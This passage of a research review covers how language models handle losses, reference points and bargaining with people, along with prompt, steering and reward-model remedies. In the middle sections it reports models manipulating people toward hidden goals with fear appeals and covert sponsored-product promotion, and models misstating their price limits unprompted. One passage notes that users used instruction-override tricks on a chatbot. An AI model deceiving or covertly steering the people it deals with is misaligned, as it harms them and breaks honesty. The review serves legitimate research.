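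Players who cared only about points could work out the opening offer by reasoning backwards from the last stage. There, player 1 would keep all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. In the middle stage, player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 points to player 1, also worth 36 after one delay. Player 2 would keep the other 40, worth 16 to player 2 after that delay. So player 1 needs to offer only 16 points at the start.

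On average, people opened by offering 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 offered people exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. That is about what people offered each other, so there is no sign that the model took advantage of them. But because its offer hardly varied, the experiment cannot show whether people would have accepted less.

People accepted 86.0% of GPT-5.4's offers below 50 points and 85.3% of other people's. Acceptance rose to 97.6% in another condition, where a participant's pay could be the points a GPT-5.4 agent had earned against somebody else, so the agent's winnings might go to a person. An offer of 40 is ten points short of an equal split in both conditions, so loss aversion relative to an equal split does not explain the rise. Concern for whoever received the money is a better explanation. However, Fu and colleagues told participants only that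 their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, and some may have hoped to benefit themselves.

GPT-5.4 also sometimes refused low offers. It rejected 41 opening offers, and in 40 cases its counteroffer, if accepted, would have left it with fewer points than it had just refused. On average it offered the person 58 or 59 points and kept about 42 for itself, worth 17 after the delay. A negotiator with a reference point near an equal split might do this, but so might a model that misjudges how much delay reduces the value of its points.

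Being labelled as AI can by itself lower what a negotiator earns. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three, where any two players could agree on how to split 12 points. All the players were people, but each saw the other two labelled as human or AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round, an average of £0.725 compared with £0.879. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals they joined.

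In some groups, the instructions said that the AI players were acting for a human. The gap there was almost as large, at £0.148 a round compared with £0.160 for AI players described as independent, although a modest difference is still possible. This is consistent with the Osaka result, because the link to a human beneficiary there changed which offers people accepted but not how much they offered, which stayed at 38.3 points on average. In both experiments, people offered an AI less even when another person stood to gain from its earnings.

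A firm that sends a model to bargain with people may therefore get worse terms than if a human had made the same offers. For the same reason, a poor result against people is weak evidence that a model bargains badly.

People may also react differently to a model's prices. Fu and colleagues cite scenario experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), in which people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. If that holds for language models, a model's opening price could influence people more than a person's would. The difference would come from what people infer from the price rather than from loss aversion.

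### Offers to people and to other models

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested whether models offer people less than they offer other AIs, as they might if they had a general tendency to exploit people. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Six models proposed splits of sums from $10 to $10,000, either for themselves or as advice to a user, and the prompt described the other player as a person or as another AI. The table shows how much more of the sum each model offered to a person than to an AI, in percentage points.

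| Model | Average | Playing for itself | Advising a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | +27 | +20 | +37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +13 | +33 | +1 |
| GPT-5 mini | +7 | +11 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | +7 | +15 | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2 | −22 | +15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −24 | −8 | −40 |

Four of the six models offered people more on average, which is evidence against a general tendency to exploit them. Google's Gemma is the clear exception. The larger Llama's average difference is close to zero only because it offered people less when playing for itself and more when advising a user.

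People often refuse low offers, so a model may offer them more to avoid refusal rather than out of kindness. The models' written explanations often mentioned this risk. GPT-5 mini's offers to people were still low, at roughly 18% of the sum when it played for itself and 4% when it advised a user.

When the user faced another person, Gemma recommended offering about 3% on average, which the other person would probably have refused. Araujo and Uhlig assume that people refuse anything below 25%, which would have left the user with nothing. No real person saw these offers, though. The players also cannot exchange messages in the game, so a model could not have framed its offer as a gain or a loss.

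### Steering people towards a hidden goal

Persuasion experiments do let a model write its own arguments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a choice, such as whether to support a government policy, how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements to take. One prompt told it to use specific manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. Another gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

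The researchers measured manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. When the prompt asked for these tactics, 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when the prompt gave only the goal. Appeals to fear were among the most common. So the model sometimes appealed to fear when the prompt told it only to persuade.

People were less likely to change their minds or act as the model urged in conversations that contained appeals to fear. This may be because such appeals put people off, or because the model used them when people were already resisting. In most comparisons, prompting the model to manipulate people was no more effective than only giving it a goal. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a trial with 233 people. Agents with a hidden incentive moved people towards harmful options,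 and giving the agents established manipulation strategies did not add to the harm.

A loss frame rewords a known outcome as a loss, whereas an appeal to fear, such as a warning that a policy will destroy jobs, adds a new claim. None of these experiments compares loss-worded and gain-worded messages that contain the same facts.

A hidden incentive can have a large effect on which product people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose a book, which they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly marked one book in five as sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to promote sponsored books, the share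 rose to 61.2%.

The study tested the chatbot with five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the chatbot promoting sponsored books reported any bias. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 55.5%, but the drop was not significant. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and 14.6% reported bias.

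The tactic closest to an appeal to loss was adding caveats and warnings, which the models did far more often for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones. The larger this difference was in a conversation, the more likely the person was to choose a sponsored book. The researchers did not control which tactics the models used, so the warnings may not have caused the choices. A warning that a novel has a slow middle also gives the reader information, which would matter even to someone who weighs gains and losses equally.

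The experiment also included a rough test of attachment. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1. Only 30% to 39% kept it, depending on the condition, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Persuasion did not significantly change that share, so the chatbots changed which book people chose without making them noticeably more attached to it. People had not yet received the book, which probably limited any attachment.

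Models are persuasive in general. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That study does not isolate loss framing either. In earlier experiments led by Hackenburg, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, the model's persuasiveness came mainly from the amount of factual information in its replies.

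Sometimes the person introduces the loss frame through the wording of a question. In the advice scenarios written by Zhang and colleagues, seven models rated the risk higher and gave more directive advice when a question stated the chance of not succeeding instead of the equivalent chance of success. Human raters, who did not know which wording produced each answer, noticed the same differences in a sample of 140 pairs. Someone who is already worried about a loss may therefore get advice that adds to the worry, even from a model with no hidden goal.

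### Isolating the loss frame

A model can also do better than a person without any appeal to losses. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with models playing suppliers. The results mostly resembled those between people, but the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Under that restriction, the models could not appeal in words to the retailers' fear of loss.

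Complexity can also put people at a disadvantage. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people negotiate a rental with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven terms. People's results held steady up to three terms and then fell. A display that estimated which agreements the landlord was likely to accept reduced the drop. A model that wins a negotiation over many terms may simply be better at keeping track of them.

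Researchers could measure the effect of loss framing by having a model sell bicycles to people, with a free service worth $40 for anyone who buys by Friday. Some prompts would tell the model to describe delay as a loss, and others would only tell it to get a good price. Counting loss-worded messages under the second kind of prompt would show how often the model uses them without being told to.

The researchers would then need to change only the wording. Software would deliver all loss-worded messages unchanged in half of the conversations where the model wrote any, and rewrite them all as gains in the other half. For example, "If you wait until Saturday, you will lose the free service" would become "If you buy by Friday, you will get the free service."

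A higher average price with the original wording would be good evidence that the loss frame works, because the model's arguments and bargaining skill would be the same in both groups when their wording first differed. The researchers should also compare how many people walk away, since a threatening message might raise the price among those who buy but drive others off. If prices have a standard deviation of $30, the researchers would need about 565 sales with each wording for an 80% chance of detecting a $5 difference at the 5% significance level.

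### False price limits

A negotiator can also mislead the other side about its reservation price. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in bargaining over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some games, only one side knew both reservation prices, and GPT-5.2 rated that side's honesty on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 4 meant fully helpful. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

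In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. The models misled the other side even though the prompts did not ask for deception.

The side that knew both limits got the smaller share of the joint gain. The buyer took 58% to 70%, depending on the model, when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them. The paper's explanation is that the uninformed side set an ambitious anchor and the informed side conceded towards it.

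The misleading claims may still have helped. The experiment had no group of informed negotiators who had to tell the truth, and such a group might have done even worse. Both sides were also models, and people might believe such claims more or less readily than models do.

A false limit could become the buyer's reference point, as a high opening offer can, or he could believe it and offer more to get a deal. A researcher could separate the two effects by later telling the buyer the true limit and checking whether the false one still affected his offers.

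### Selling through an agent

A person can also be the principal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about which belongings they wanted to sell, what they wanted to buy, and at what prices. Their agents then traded in an office marketplace without consulting them again. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

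All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran three more copies of the market for comparison, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

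The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A sample this small could easily fail to show a moderate preference for Opus. The agents also bought and sold different items in each market, which may have hidden a difference of a few dollars.

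These results don't suggest that Opus did better by exploiting loss aversion, since it bargained with other Claude models. But an owner's attachment to her belongings can still affect such a market through the instructions she gives her agent. If the people in Kahneman and colleagues' mug experiment had used agents, the median seller would have told hers not to accept less than $7.12, and the median buyer would have told his not to pay more than $2.87. The two agents could not have agreed on a price, even if each weighed gains and losses equally, because each would have been following its principal's limit.

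Project Deal provides weak evidence that owners' asking prices influence sale prices. Owners who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in the interviews. After accounting for asking prices, the difference in sale price was only about $1 and not statistically significant. The higher asking prices may have raised the sale prices, or these owners may have had more valuable things to sell.

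Anthropic did not test whether owners asked more for their belongings than they would have paid for them. A researcher could test this by giving mugs to a random half of the participants and having a model interview everyone about prices. The agents would then trade in two copies of the market, one where the stated prices were strict limits and one where they were only preferences. If owners named higher prices than buyers and trade was much lower under strict limits, the agents would be passing on the owners' endowment effect. More trade when prices were only preferences would not always be an improvement, because an owner who is fond of her mug may not want to sell it for $4.

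Fear of ending up without a deal could affect the negotiation in a similar way. Liang and Xu distinguish how much a principal loses from delay from how patient the prompt tells the agent to be. The prompted patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the profit. An owner who dreads keeping an unsold bike might tell her agent to settle quickly and so give up some of the profit, even if she would lose little by waiting.

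Instructions had a much stronger effect here than in Project Deal, where telling agents to be aggressive had no significant effect on how often items sold or, after adjusting for asking prices, on how much they sold for. Telling an agent to be aggressive may change its tone more than its offers, whereas an instruction about patience directly concerns how long to hold out.

### People who exploit models

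People can take advantage of models too. Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023), in *Negotiating with LLMs*, invited visitors at a public event to haggle with GPT-3.5 Turbo over a used car. The model opened at $45,000, and the visitors knew the car was worth between $10,000 and $50,000. About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal, and the prices varied widely.

Some visitors got the model to agree to irrational prices by holding it to its earlier statements, giving it misleading context, or using known tricks for making chatbots ignore their instructions. The model also made mistakes on its own, such as raising its own price for no reason. But the prompt told it to negotiate hard and to agree on a fair price without setting a minimum, so even an absurdly low price did not break an explicit limit.

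No one seems to have repeated this experiment with a current model. The closest recent evidence comes from *TERMS-Bench*, where the other side is a program rather than a person. Some of the program's messages contained cues about its position that a good negotiator could have used to get a better deal. Every model did worse with the cues than without them. Friendly cues led models to concede too much, and signs of pressure made their behaviour unreliable.

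Loss aversion might explain why a model responds poorly to pressure, if the model treats a failed deal as a loss and a threat makes failure seem more likely. But it does not explain why models concede more to a friendly opponent, who does not threaten them with a loss. Bergemann and colleagues attribute bad deals to training that rewards agreeableness, which fits that result better. A person might then get a lower price from such a model by being friendly than by making threats, although the benchmark did not test this with people.

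## Changing the behaviour with prompts

Whoever deploys a model as a negotiator writes its prompt, so the easiest way to correct a bias would be to add a sentence or two. In questionnaires, such additions can change a model's choices a great deal, but asking the model to be rational does little, and describing the bias to it can make the bias worse. There is much less evidence from negotiations.

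### A rational role

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions about decisions and beliefs to twelve models from 2022 to 2024, 100 times each. One question tests for a reference point by changing how much the model has already received. In the first version, it has received $1,000 and chooses between gaining another $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000.

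Someone who cares only about final wealth should choose the same way in both versions. Like most people, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option in the first version and gambled in the second, and they did so every time. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both.

Bini and colleagues then added a sentence that gave the model the role of a rational investor who follows expected utility. Expected utility is the standard theory of rational choice, in which the chooser values each final outcome and weights it by its probability. The added sentence raised the share of rational answers to the six preference questions by 4.3 percentage points, averaged over the twelve models. The gain was 4.0 points on the three questions drawn from prospect theory. Giving the model the role of a real-world retail investor instead lowered the share by 3.9 points on the preference questions.

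These changes are small, since several of the larger models gave the typical human answer to at least half of the preference questions. The role had more effect on how the models described their answers. The share of answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the share the models labelled analytical rather than intuitive rose by 11.4 points.

When Bini and colleagues controlled for confidence and reasoning type, the effect of the role on rational answers almost disappeared. They conclude that the role works through these two variables. But they had the model give its choice first, then its confidence, a short explanation and its reasoning type. Because the model writes these in order, the reported confidence and reasoning type may describe a choice it has already made rather than cause it. A negotiating agent may therefore sound more certain after such a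 prompt without having reasoned differently.

### Procedures and general warnings

A longer prompt added a four-step procedure to the rational role. For each option, the model had to list every possible level of total wealth, calculate the utility of each, multiply by the probabilities and add up the results. The prompt specified a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. It also instructed the model to consider total wealth and not gains or losses alone, so a model that followed the steps would not need a reference point. If utility is the square root of wealth, for instance, the sure $1,500 has a utility of about 38.7 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 38.2, whichever version of the question the model is given.

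The procedure did not help. On the three prospect-theory questions, the share of rational answers was about 10 points lower than with the one-sentence role, although the difference was not statistically significant. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information gets in the way. The answer format may also have contributed, because it put the choice first and limited the explanation to fewer than 50 words, which left the models little room to calculate before choosing. None of the twelve models was a reasoning model, and one that works through the steps before answering might do better.

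Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried a more general instruction on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It told the models to think carefully and rely on "the objective facts and expected outcomes". To test for biases in judgement and decisions, the researchers used the business scenarios that Malberg and colleagues wrote, each with and without a detail meant to trigger a bias. They counted an answer as accurate if the model gave the same answer without the trigger. On average, the instruction lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

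That average combines opposite effects. The instruction helped with framing but made answers worse in some tests of financial reasoning, including mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose). A prompt that makes a negotiator less sensitive to loss wording may therefore leave its attachment to a purchase price unchanged, or even strengthen it.

However, this kind of accuracy can fall without an increase in bias. For example, a model might answer 60% without the trigger and 70% with it. If the instruction led it to answer 40% in both cases, the trigger would no longer have any effect, but the new answer would be further from the original 60%. A fair test has to add the instruction to the prompts with and without the trigger, then compare the two answers.

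### Emotions in the prompt and inside the model

Emotional prompts have much larger effects. Tak and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with reasoning switched on, choose between a sure gain and a chance of a larger one. With no emotion in the prompt, it switched sharply from the sure gain to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. With fear in the prompt, it hardly ever gambled at any odds. With anger, it gambled more, even when the sure gain was worth more. Fear and anger push people in the same directions, but far less strongly. Milder wording did not reliably weaken the effect on the model.

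An example in the paper suggests why. The model works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user has told it to act afraid and a frightened character would refuse. A prompt describing a negotiator as anxious about losing money might produce a similar caricature, and a researcher would learn little from it about how the model itself treats losses.

Tak and colleagues also induced emotions without mentioning them in the prompt. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used activation steering, adding a pattern associated with fear or another emotion to these numbers while the model was answering.

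Steering Qwen3 towards fear made it more cautious, and stronger steering had a larger effect, but the model still gambled more as the odds improved. In gambles with a possible loss, steering added a fixed reluctance to accept the gamble. This is separate from λ, although fear has been linked to a higher λ in people. Steering was also less reliable than prompting, and neither method removed the model's tendency to sell for less than it would pay.

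The experiment closest to bargaining was an ultimatum game in which Qwen3 accepted or refused proposed splits. When Tak and colleagues induced sadness or disgust, the model refused more unfair offers, as people do in those states. An emotional prompt could therefore make a model refuse deals that are profitable for its principal. But Qwen3 could not make counteroffers, and refusing an unfair split may have more to do with fairness than with loss aversion. The researchers leave bargaining to future work.

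Huang and colleagues used steering to reduce biases. They measured how a model's activations differed between prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted that difference from the activations while the model answered. This cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Llama's results on 25 general benchmarks hardly changed, but the steering that reduced Qwen's judgement biases lowered its results by 19 points.

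Patterns chosen at random also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual processing rather than from removing a specific bias. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which firms that rent a proprietary model normally lack.

### Descriptions of how people behave

In Bini and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that backfired most added a summary of prospect theory to the rational role and told the model to avoid the mistakes described. Compared with the role alone, this prompt lowered the share of rational answers to the three prospect-theory questions by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20. The share of rational answers was also roughly 25 points lower than with no added prompt.

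*Mimicry without understanding* examines this copying more closely. The researchers told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses that paid $6 on tails and cost between $2 and $7 on heads. In one version, most people refused to risk $4 or more. In the other, most people accepted every toss except the one that could cost $7. The researchers then offered the models the same tosses.

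In another test, the prompt contained the abstract of a real paper on loss aversion. The table shows the average λ of the models' own choices after each text.

| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment, loss-averse people | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Invented experiment, gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
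| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Qwen seems to have copied the majority almost exactly. The researchers calculated λ by dividing the $6 gain by the largest loss a model accepted and by the smallest loss it refused, then averaging the two results. In the loss-averse version of the invented experiment, half the people risked $3 and most refused to risk $4. A model that accepted the $3 toss and refused the $4 toss would have a λ of (6/3 + 6/4)/2 = 1.75, and Qwen's was 1.74. A model that copied the gain-seeking majority would have a λ of (6/6 + 6/7)/2 = 0.93, which is also very close to Qwen's figure. GPT-4o's choices moved in the same directions but not as far.

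The evidence behind the description made little difference. Both models copied the behaviour reported in an experiment on 43 people about as much as that in one on 10,583. They also copied behaviour that revealed no preference. In another test, the researchers described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would choose the larger amount whichever currency it was in. Both models still went on to favour Tenits, and in its explanations GPT-4o inferred a human preference for them in every session.

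The models copied people's preferences less often when doing so meant giving up value. When people had a real preference for one currency, in 37.5% of sessions the models chose a sure 10 units in that currency over a lottery worth the same, but not in the other currency. This fell to 17.0% when the sure amount was only 5 units, half the value of the lottery.

The results with real abstracts partly reflect instruction-following, because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which described loss-averse people. GPT-4o's λ was 1.52 when it received the whole paper instead of the abstract, and 1.09 when it received no text. The prompt with the invented experiment did not restrict the models to the information provided, so its results are better evidence that models copy what they read.

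The question format also mattered. When GPT-4o answered all the tosses together instead of one after another, the description of human behaviour changed its choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal. Accepting and refusing those tosses are worth the same on average, so copying people does not lower average winnings. But listing gambles together does not always reduce loss aversion. It made Kimi K2.5 more loss-averse in Marks and Vollberg's test, which did not describe human behaviour.

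A firm could easily put such a description into a negotiating prompt without meaning to change the agent's preferences. For example, a market briefing might mention that owners rarely sell for less than they paid. The seller's agent could treat this as a rule to follow and turn down good offers, although none of these experiments tested a negotiation.

### A score to maximise while bargaining

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tests a prompt in actual negotiations. It gives the buyer a formula to maximise as the talks go on. When there is only one product for sale, the formula is:

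score = 1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049

CS = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

NP = (seller's opening price − price) / (seller's opening price − seller's cost)

CS (consumer surplus) measures how much of the possible saving the buyer gets, and NP (negotiation power) measures how far the buyer has moved the seller from the opening price. The constant rewards the buyer for getting the item it wanted. The researchers fitted the weights to people's choices between pairs of finished negotiations. Because the buyer does not know the seller's cost, the researchers prompt it to assume the lowest realistic figure and to keep updating CS and NP.

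The table compares buyers with and without the formula when they bargained over a single product with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller. Profit is the buyer's budget minus the price, or zero if there was no deal. Every buyer made a deal at least 99% of the time.

| Buyer | Average price without formula | Average price with formula | Profit without formula | Profit with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $278.60 | $270.10 | $22.50 | $30.70 |
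| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $286.70 | $276.90 | $14.40 | $24.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $295.00 | $281.50 | $6.10 | $19.60 |

The improvement is clear, but much of it may come from thinking about the seller rather than from the formula. In one set of negotiations, when the buyer had the formula, 26% of the sentences in its written reasoning mentioned the seller's costs, profits or likely moves, compared with 2% without the formula. The researchers then wrote a prompt with no formula, which told the buyer to estimate the seller's lowest price, judge how flexible the seller was and consider how the next offer might influence the seller. With GPT-4o as the buyer of a single product, this prompt raised the average score from 1.12 to 1.64, slightly above the 1.61 reached with the formula.

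The formula also turns the seller's opening price into a reference point. Suppose the buyer has a budget of $500, the seller's cost is $400 and they agree on $450. The buyer's score is about 2.20 if the seller opened at $550 and about 2.13 if the seller opened at $520, so buying the same camera at the same price counts as a better deal when the seller started higher.

The formula contains no loss aversion, since every extra dollar lowers the score by the same amount, but it does give the buyer an incentive to agree. With the $550 opening, a buyer that pays its whole $500 budget makes no profit but still scores about 1.40 for getting the camera and talking the seller down by $50, whereas the researchers score a failed negotiation as zero.

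### Whether prompts weaken a reference point in a negotiation

The formula could lower the price a buyer pays without reducing the influence of the opening offer. The MERIT experiments varied the opening only for buyers without the formula. Among these buyers, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $444.60 on average after an opening of $550 and $432.10 after one of $520, so each extra dollar in the opening added about 42 cents to the price. If the formula reduced both prices by $20, the opening would have just as much influence. To show that the formula weakens this influence, the researchers would have to find a smaller gap between the two prices when buyers have the formula.

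Takenami and colleagues provide the best evidence that a prompt can protect a negotiator. Their warning about the seller's anchor halved the harm to o1, though it may have made the buyer haggle harder whatever the opening offer. In the other experiments, roles, procedures, emotions and descriptions affected answers to questionnaires or single choices, but those experiments did not test whether the effects carry over to a series of offers.

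A stronger test would vary the reference point and the instruction independently. In the carpenter example, assume that her table costs $60 to make and that she values a failed sale at zero. Half the prompts would say that her last table sold for $90, and the other half $70. Within each half, some prompts would add the instruction under test. A scripted buyer would make final offers at different prices to find the lowest one she accepts. The data table below uses the earlier formula with m = 0.5 and λ = 2 to show what different instructions would do.

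| Effect of the added instruction | Lowest price if last table sold for $90 | Lowest price if last table sold for $70 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 | $65 | $10 |
| Makes her $5 tougher | $80 | $70 | $10 |
| Removes loss aversion only (λ = 1) | $70 | $63.33 | $6.67 |
| Removes the reference point | $60 | $60 | $0 |

Only the last two instructions reduce the influence of the earlier sale. With a single sale price, researchers could not tell them apart from an instruction that only made the carpenter more willing to accept low offers. They should also include a neutral text of the same length, in case any long addition changes her behaviour.

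The instruction should probably not mention loss aversion, because models readily copy descriptions of it. It could state that the earlier price is irrelevant to this sale and that any price above $60 is a profit. If the carpenter then accepted $61 whatever the last table had sold for, her principal would not need to know whether the bias was gone or she was only following the instruction. The researchers would still need to check that the instruction keeps working throughout a long negotiation, especially if the buyer keeps mentioning the earlier price.

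## Changing the behaviour with training

Training changes the model itself, whereas a prompt works only as long as the model keeps following it. Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of mostly human writing. Its developers then tune it on example requests with good answers, and often on people's ratings of its own answers. Some add reinforcement learning on outcomes, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

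A bias about losses could enter or leave at any of these stages. Human writing describes many people who refuse favourable bets, and models could learn to imitate them in pretraining, as they do when a prompt describes such a person. Raters who dislike losses may prefer cautious answers. A reward for profit could teach a negotiator to disregard an old purchase price, or it could introduce a new reference point. Research on pretraining and tuning uses small, mostly older models. Reinforcement learning has clearly made some models tougher bargainers, but studies of this measure offers and profits rather than loss aversion.

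### Tuned models and their untuned versions

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with tuned models from the same families. One test looked for the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome. The model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by four, so someone who follows expected utility should choose the same prize both times. Many people switch to the sure $3,000.

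The score was the rise in the share of answers that favoured the $3,000 option. It was 0.00 for OpenAI's original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version tuned on instructions, and 0.67 for one also tuned on human feedback. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with tuning. The researchers concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies such biases.

But a model that ignores the question also scores zero, and untuned models often continue a question instead of answering it. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities that the untuned models assigned to each possible answer, whereas the tuned models wrote their own answers. Tuning may have revealed a bias that was already there. The test involves no losses, so it doesn't measure λ. The experiment's other two tests, on inferior third options and the logic of arguments, don't measure loss aversion or the effect of ownership.

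### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and tuning with a method they call cross-tuning. They tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which change chance elements such as the order of the examples. The two models tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar biases if biases come from the tuning data, whereas the two versions of OLMo should if biases come from pretraining.

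The researchers scored the models on 32 biases. Thirty came from Malberg and colleagues' business scenarios, including loss aversion, the endowment effect, framing, anchoring and the disposition effect. The other two were the certainty effect and a bias in judging arguments. They then measured how clearly the scores separated when the models were grouped in different ways, on a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means no separation. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, while grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining also mattered more than tuning data in six models that other developers had tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

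A score of 0.104 is still a weak separation. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the result does not prove that human writing is the source of the biases. The overall pattern may not hold for every bias. The table shows average scores for the four biases closest to bargaining. A positive score means the bias is in the usual human direction.

| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
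|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

The framing and anchoring scores depend mostly on the pretrained model, but the loss-aversion scores depend on the tuning data. With 32 biases, a few exceptions could arise by chance. The scores are also unstable. The version of OLMo that its developers tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.02 for loss aversion, not 0.19. The three T5 models tuned on Flan, which differed only in random seed, scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 for the endowment effect.

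Even a model that weighs losses and gains equally (λ = 1) should refuse the gamble in the loss-aversion question. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining shapes a model's biases in general, but it therefore doesn't establish where loss aversion comes from. The negative endowment scores are consistent with Tak and colleagues' finding that some small models name lower prices as sellers than as buyers.

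### Giving biased ratings less weight

When developers tune a model on human ratings, they usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer with the higher score. If one answer scores two points higher than the other, people prefer it 88% of the time when β = 1, but only about 52% of the time when β = 0.05. A rating with a low β therefore gives the reward model little information about which answer is better.

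Developers normally use the same β for every rating. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each rating its own. A language model acted as a judge and estimated the probability D that the rater's choice reflected a bias. The researchers then set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. With these values, a rating with D = 0.3 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05. If the reward model initially scores the two answers equally, the rating with D = 0.3 moves it about 20 times as strongly as the other.

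The researchers turned Malberg and colleagues' questions on 29 biases into choices between the least and the most biased answer. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, Mistral 7B chose the less biased answer 42.4% of the time. After training with a β of 1 for every rating, that rate fell to 1.8%, because the model had learned to choose the answers that most raters preferred. After training with a separate β for each rating, the rate was 67.6%.

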